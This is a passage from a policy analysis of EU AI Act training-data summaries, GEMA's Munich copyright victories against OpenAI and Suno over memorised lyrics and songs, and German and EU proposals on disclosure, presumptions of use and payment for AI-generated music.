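The think tank Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) objects to fuller disclosure on economic grounds. It argues that negotiating with millions of rightholders would often cost more than the licences are worth, so it makes sense to leave small websites out of the summary. Collecting societies exist to reduce these costs, but Bruegel replies that they would only take over the problem of tracking and valuing each use. Tracking is hard partly because providers do not disclose what they use, so that difficulty is not an independent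 reason against disclosure. Valuation would remain difficult even with a complete list, because it is hard to determine how much one song contributed to a model.

### What providers had published by late 2026

The duty applies to models placed on the EU market from 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that this delay covered the models then dominating the market, and that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to extend it.

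The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change these powers or their starting date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

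In the year without enforcement, the largest providers mostly ignored the Template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in a January 2026 search, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. It also assessed a similar document from Microsoft, though it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as a summary. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

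The number of published summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. The same research group had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by late 2026. At the later count, it also found 46 models without a summary that it thought should have one. Most big developers now publish something, though often not for every model.

The quality of the summaries varies widely. Blankvoort and colleagues score each one on up to 242 points for how much it discloses and how usable the information is. The best grades go to small, mostly European projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summaries for its largest models received a C and a D+. These grades do not establish a breach of the law, because the researchers treat optional fields as mandatory. A model trained only on licensed data can also score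 well while revealing little, because the Template requires little information about licences.

The gaps in the mandatory fields are more telling. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the Template requires this of every provider that trains on crawled data. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not identify the snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, for example, names Common Crawl as a source of text and describes the other public data sets in general terms.

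Even if the lyric in the example had appeared on the large portal, the songwriter would therefore have been little better off in August 2026, because no provider had published the list that should have included the portal. In most cases, the songwriter also could not have checked the right snapshot of Common Crawl. GEMA's complaint about transparency was stronger by then than when GEMA first made it, but the providers were responsible for part of the failure. The AI Office could correct that part without a change to the law.

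The AI Office acted soon after it gained its powers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that observers had expected it to begin with safety and security. On 24 August, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, and it also launched a complaint tool, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen said the requests also concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the AI Office insists on complete forms, GEMA will get lists of domains and perhaps the dates of snapshots, but not song titles. It may get nothing from companies that make only music generators.

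## How GEMA has sought proof and payment without a list of works

GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 and Suno, an American company whose software generates complete songs, in January 2025, both in the Munich Regional Court, without waiting for evidence from the AI Act. It had no list of training data, so it tested what the products would produce. In ZEVEDI's *Generative KI und die Musikbranche*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, calls this a detour. He explains that if a system outputs a known song, that is strong evidence, though not strict proof, that the provider trained on it.

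Welp also claims in the interview that no transparency rules exist in Germany, the EU or anywhere else. This is wrong, because Article 53 had applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The claim is correct only for rules that would identify individual works.

### Lyrics from ChatGPT

The evidence against OpenAI was easy to collect. According to Förster (2026), it took only a prompt telling ChatGPT to act as an expert on lyrics and a plain question about the words of a song. GEMA points out that ChatGPT could produce the lyrics without internet access, so it could not have looked them up. The case covered nine lyrics, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. Welp says that choruses often came out complete, and verses at least in a recognisably similar form.

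On 11 November 2025, the court ruled for GEMA. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. They concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. The court treated this as a copy under copyright law that the exception for text and data mining does not cover. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges considered this so clear that they saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice.

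The finding of memorisation also helps GEMA because a copy inside a finished model can exist in Germany even if the provider did all its training in California.

Courts disagree about whether such a copy exists. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, an English judge held that the model's weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The two decisions concern different models, laws and evidence, so both could be right. But a provider arguing that models only learn patterns can now cite the English judgment.

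### Songs from Suno

GEMA's second case was about music rather than lyrics, which made it harder to prove. GEMA chose six compositions: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". For each one, it entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style into Suno, but gave no instructions on melody, harmony or rhythm. It then transcribed the results into notation and compared them with the originals. The judges listened to both versions during the hearing in March 2026. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that they also considered expert opinions from both parties but refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert.

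GEMA needed between four and 176 attempts per song to get a similar output. Suno argued that GEMA had narrowed the prompts until the model was almost bound to produce something similar. The court disagreed because the prompts contained no musical instructions, and repeating a prompt does not change its content. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects an appeal to focus on this finding.

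The court's conclusion on memorisation is convincing, since even 176 attempts would hardly produce the melody and harmony of "Daddy Cool" by accident. But the number of attempts weakens GEMA's case on how often ordinary users would obtain such copies. As a result, the court was not satisfied that Suno had made some of the songs available to the public "at a time of the user's choosing", and GEMA lost that claim, although it won on a broader right of communication to the public.

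On 31 July 2026, the court largely upheld GEMA's case. It found that the models Suno kept on German servers contained the six works, and it held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. As in the OpenAI case, it refused to apply the text and data mining exception to memorised works. It also refused because Suno had got around YouTube's copy protection and so lacked lawful access, and neither reason depended on GEMA's opt-out.

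Suno also argued in its defence that a provider that publishes the summary required by Article 53 has met its copyright obligations. The court rejected this because the summary is meant to help rightholders enforce their rights and does not replace a licence.

### Training in the United States

Suno had copied the songs for training in the US and relied on fair use, a US defence that permits some uses without a licence. It also denied that a Munich court had jurisdiction. But Germany's law on collecting societies lets a society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court, and the judges applied this rule to the training in the US too. The EU's rules on conflicts of law required them to apply US copyright law, which they researched themselves.

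The court found that all four factors of the fair use test weighed against Suno. Its outputs closely resembled the originals and could replace them on the market, and its circumvention of YouTube's protection suggested bad faith. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the decision as the first European ruling on AI training carried out in the US.

This is a considerable success for GEMA, but others will find it difficult to repeat. A songwriter or record label cannot rely on a jurisdiction rule made for collecting societies. The reasoning on fair use also depends heavily on the similar outputs, so it is less useful against a provider whose filters block such outputs. American courts are also free to interpret their own law differently.

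Neither judgment was final when issued. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists that case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Suno said it disagreed with the ruling and would consider an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026).

### What the lawsuits prove about disclosure

GEMA won twice without a list of works, which weakens its claim that rightholders cannot enforce their rights without one. But in the Suno case, it had more than the models' outputs to rely on. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that Suno did not dispute training on the six songs. GEMA could also cite statements Suno had made in American court proceedings. It needed the outputs to show that the models had memorised the songs and could reproduce them. GEMA would find it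 harder to prove its case against a provider that admitted nothing.

The method also favours famous songs. The six compositions include some of the best-known pop songs of the past 50 years, and many copies of them are online. The method doesn't help members whose works a model never reproduces. GEMA could have used more works but limited the number to keep the burden of evidence manageable, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*.

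Welp says that no individual could afford such a case, because a claimant who wins in Germany recovers legal fees only according to a fixed scale, far below the real expense. The court awarded GEMA €5,049.70 for its legal costs before the lawsuit. Welp thinks it would be impractical to prove use work by work against every provider.

The court ordered Suno to give GEMA information about its use of the songs since 1 July 2023. Suno must also pay damages, in an amount still to be set. But the order concerns the six works and came after GEMA had proved its case, whereas GEMA wants providers to disclose what they used before anybody has to sue.

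### The demands of February 2026

GEMA (2026) put its wishes to the Bundestag's culture committee in a submission dated 19 February. There were five main demands.

The first demand was for a comprehensive duty of transparency about training content. GEMA repeated its argument that disclosure would make proof easier and lead to licences. It did not specify a format or explicitly ask for providers to identify every work, so the demand was less precise than its AI Charter.

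Secondly, GEMA asked for a presumption of use against providers that fail to meet certain duties, such as transparency.

The third demand was a simpler opt-out without technical or formal requirements. GEMA depends on others to attach machine-readable notices, and Welp said in the podcast that nobody could do this for every copy online, including amateur recordings. GEMA nevertheless opposed a central register of opt-outs. It wanted the law to require providers to approach collecting societies and other large rightholders, which already keep databases of their works. This would be convenient for GEMA, but it would also spare providers from searching millions of web pages for notices.

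Fourth, GEMA argued that copyright law should apply where people use an AI tool, regardless of where the provider trained it. GEMA acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals already extend the copyright policy requirement to training abroad, but doubted that rightholders could enforce this themselves. Five months later, the Suno judgment gave GEMA a way to sue over training in the United States, though only under American law.

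Finally, GEMA wanted creators to share in the income from AI-generated content that competes with their works, even if nobody can find an infringement in it. It cited figures from the streaming service Deezer showing that about 39% of newly uploaded tracks were entirely AI-generated. Welp conceded in the podcast that whether anyone listens to this music is a separate question. GEMA left the design of the payment open but noted that collecting societies could play an important part.

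### How a presumption of use would work

Suppose a composer believes that a provider trained its model on her string quartet, which the model has never reproduced. At present, she has to prove this but has no way to. Under a presumption of use, she would instead have to show that the provider had breached its duty of disclosure. The court would then assume that the provider had used the quartet unless the provider proved otherwise, for instance by searching its archived training data. Providers whose records weren't good enough to do this would have a reason to start keeping better ones or to take a licence.

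GEMA named two models for the rule. One was an own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had backed in January 2026. Such reports can urge the Commission to act but do not make law. The other was a bill filed in the French Senate on 12 December 2025 to create a presumption that AI providers have used cultural content. GESAC and other allies of GEMA had asked for something similar in 2023.

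The presumption is probably the most useful of the five demands, because it works without a complete list of works and makes the company that could have kept better records bear the consequences of poor ones. But its strength depends on which duty a provider must breach to trigger it. If the duty is only to fill in the Commission's Template, a provider can avoid the presumption by completing the form correctly, even without naming any songs. Developers of pure music generators probably fall outside Article 53 and so would have no duty to breach. The presumption would therefore help GEMA most if lawmakers combined it with a broader and more detailed duty.

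GEMA's version of the presumption could also be too broad. Read literally, it would let any rightholder invoke the presumption after a provider's lapse, even for a work that was never online. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring some evidence that the provider had access to the work. Like disclosure, a presumption would settle only whether the provider used a work, not whether the provider needed a licence.

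German courts already apply the "GEMA presumption", which is easily confused with this proposal. They presume that GEMA represents the rights in music that somebody has played, so a bar owner who says otherwise must prove it. Welp (2026), in *Lizenzierung für KI-Audionutzungen von Werken*, argues that courts should extend this presumption to AI-generated music, so that a user who claims no human wrote a song would have to prove it. This may work while human composers write most of the music people play, but the presumption becomes less justified as bars and radio stations use more AI music.

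### The two-part licence

GEMA has offered AI companies a licence since September 2024. Under the first part of the licence, which GEMA describes in *Two components*, the provider of a generative AI service pays 30% of the net income from its model or system. This covers both training and the generation of output. If there is little or no income, the provider pays a minimum fee that depends on how much output the service produces. The licence is for services on the German market, so it doesn't matter where the training took place.

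The second part applies when somebody uses the generated music afterwards, for example on a streaming platform or as background music in a shop. GEMA sets no percentage for this part but wants creators to receive at least as much as they would for music made entirely by humans.

For a music generator, 30% is a high rate, particularly as the provider may also need permission from record labels. It is less clear how the rate would apply to a general chatbot, most of whose income has nothing to do with music. The legal basis for the second part is also weak where an AI song resembles no existing one. GEMA maintains that such output contains protectable elements of the training works, but a court would normally ask which elements of which song. Payment for unrecognisable output probably requires new legislation.

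GEMA says that the licence is not yet established on the market. The large record companies have made more progress with the same products. Warner Music has a licensing deal with Suno, and Universal Music has one with Udio (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). GEMA also sells PLAI, a data set of licensed music, to developers of tools for tasks such as transcription. In that case the training data is known, because GEMA and its partners supply it.

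Welp does not think GEMA would need a list of works to distribute the licence fees. GEMA already collects money from restaurants without recording what they play, and divides it using other indicators of which music people use. Little-known writers would also get a share. This is reassuring for members, but it removes one of the better practical arguments for making AI companies disclose each work they trained on.

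### Brussels and Berlin in late 2026

The dispute returned to the legislature in the autumn. The Commission had consulted the public on copyright and, according to Cornelißen, plans a legislative package for the second quarter of 2027 that will deal partly with copyright. It has not published a draft.

In his opinion of 3 November in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) favoured applying the text and data mining exception to training, though he cautioned that some of his views on matters the case did not require him to decide were provisional. The opinion is less damaging to GEMA's two victories than it might appear, because both judgments rest on what the models retained. The Munich court also accepts that the exception covers the copying that prepares works for analysis. If the Court of Justice decided that the exception also covers memorised works, GEMA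 would lose the main ground the two judgments share.

On 20 November, the culture ministers of 15 member states, including Germany, France and Spain, urged the Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible. GEMA's Tobias Holzmüller called this a significant step and thanked the German minister, Wolfram Weimer, for leading it (Schlinger, 2026, *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*).

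A week later, the news agency dpa reported on the German government's response to the consultation. The government proposed that providers pay when their systems generate content that competes with human works, and that collecting societies pass the money on. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had explained the reasoning on 9 November, saying that EU law governs content generated in the EU wherever the provider trained the model. The proposal would also require providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law, and would make it easier for rightholders to opt out and to check whether providers respect their opt-outs.

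Much of this matches what GEMA asked for in February. However, only rightholders who release their works for training free of charge would reportedly share in the money. Those who opt out would have to negotiate their own licences.

| | GEMA's licence | German proposal, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Covered by the 30% share | Free for works in the scheme |
| Generating output | Covered by the 30% share | Provider pays; no rate reported |
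| Later use of output | Separate share for creators | No separate payment reported |
| Works with an opt-out | Available under licence | Excluded from the new payment |

GEMA has opted out for its entire repertoire. If the proposal became law in this form, its members would receive nothing from the new scheme until GEMA withdrew the opt-out, which would mean giving up the claim to be paid for training. The choice would divide members, because a writer of famous songs might do better with licences, backed by the threat of a lawsuit like the one against Suno, while a composer whose work never appears in any output has little bargaining power and might prefer a small but certain payment. Members have assigned the power to opt out to GEMA, so GEMA would have to decide whether to let them choose individually.

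The choice would also affect how much disclosure matters to members. Those in the scheme would be paid without proving that anyone had used their works, but those who opted out would still need to know whether providers had respected the opt-out.

### The objections and the interests behind them

Bitkom objects to the cost of such rules, much of which its members would bear, and considers registries impractical. Its doubts about registries deserve more attention because GEMA also rejects a central opt-out register.

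Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences of that name, fears harm to open uses of works. It has no AI revenue to protect, though its mission gives it an interest in the issue. The concern is reasonable because a charge on output could apply equally to a developer that had trained only on works in the public domain, unless lawmakers made an exemption.

The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, warned of lost growth in a paper funded by Meta, which develops AI models and would have to pay. Its warning warrants the same caution as Goldmedia's forecast of lost income, which GEMA and SACEM paid for. In its response, the German government warned that new rules could make the underlying AI models more expensive or less available in Europe. This carries more weight because the government was arguing against its own proposal.

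Collecting societies also have an interest in such a payment, because they would administer the money and deduct their costs from it, as they do from their other income. Cornelißen notes that Robert Staats of VG Wort, the German collecting society for authors, had outlined a similar payment in November 2025 as his personal view, and that GEMA followed in February. There is no proof that the government took the idea from them. The societies' interest is a good reason for lawmakers to limit the deductions and let rightholders decide whether to join, but it does not make a payment wrong, and somebody has to distribute the money.
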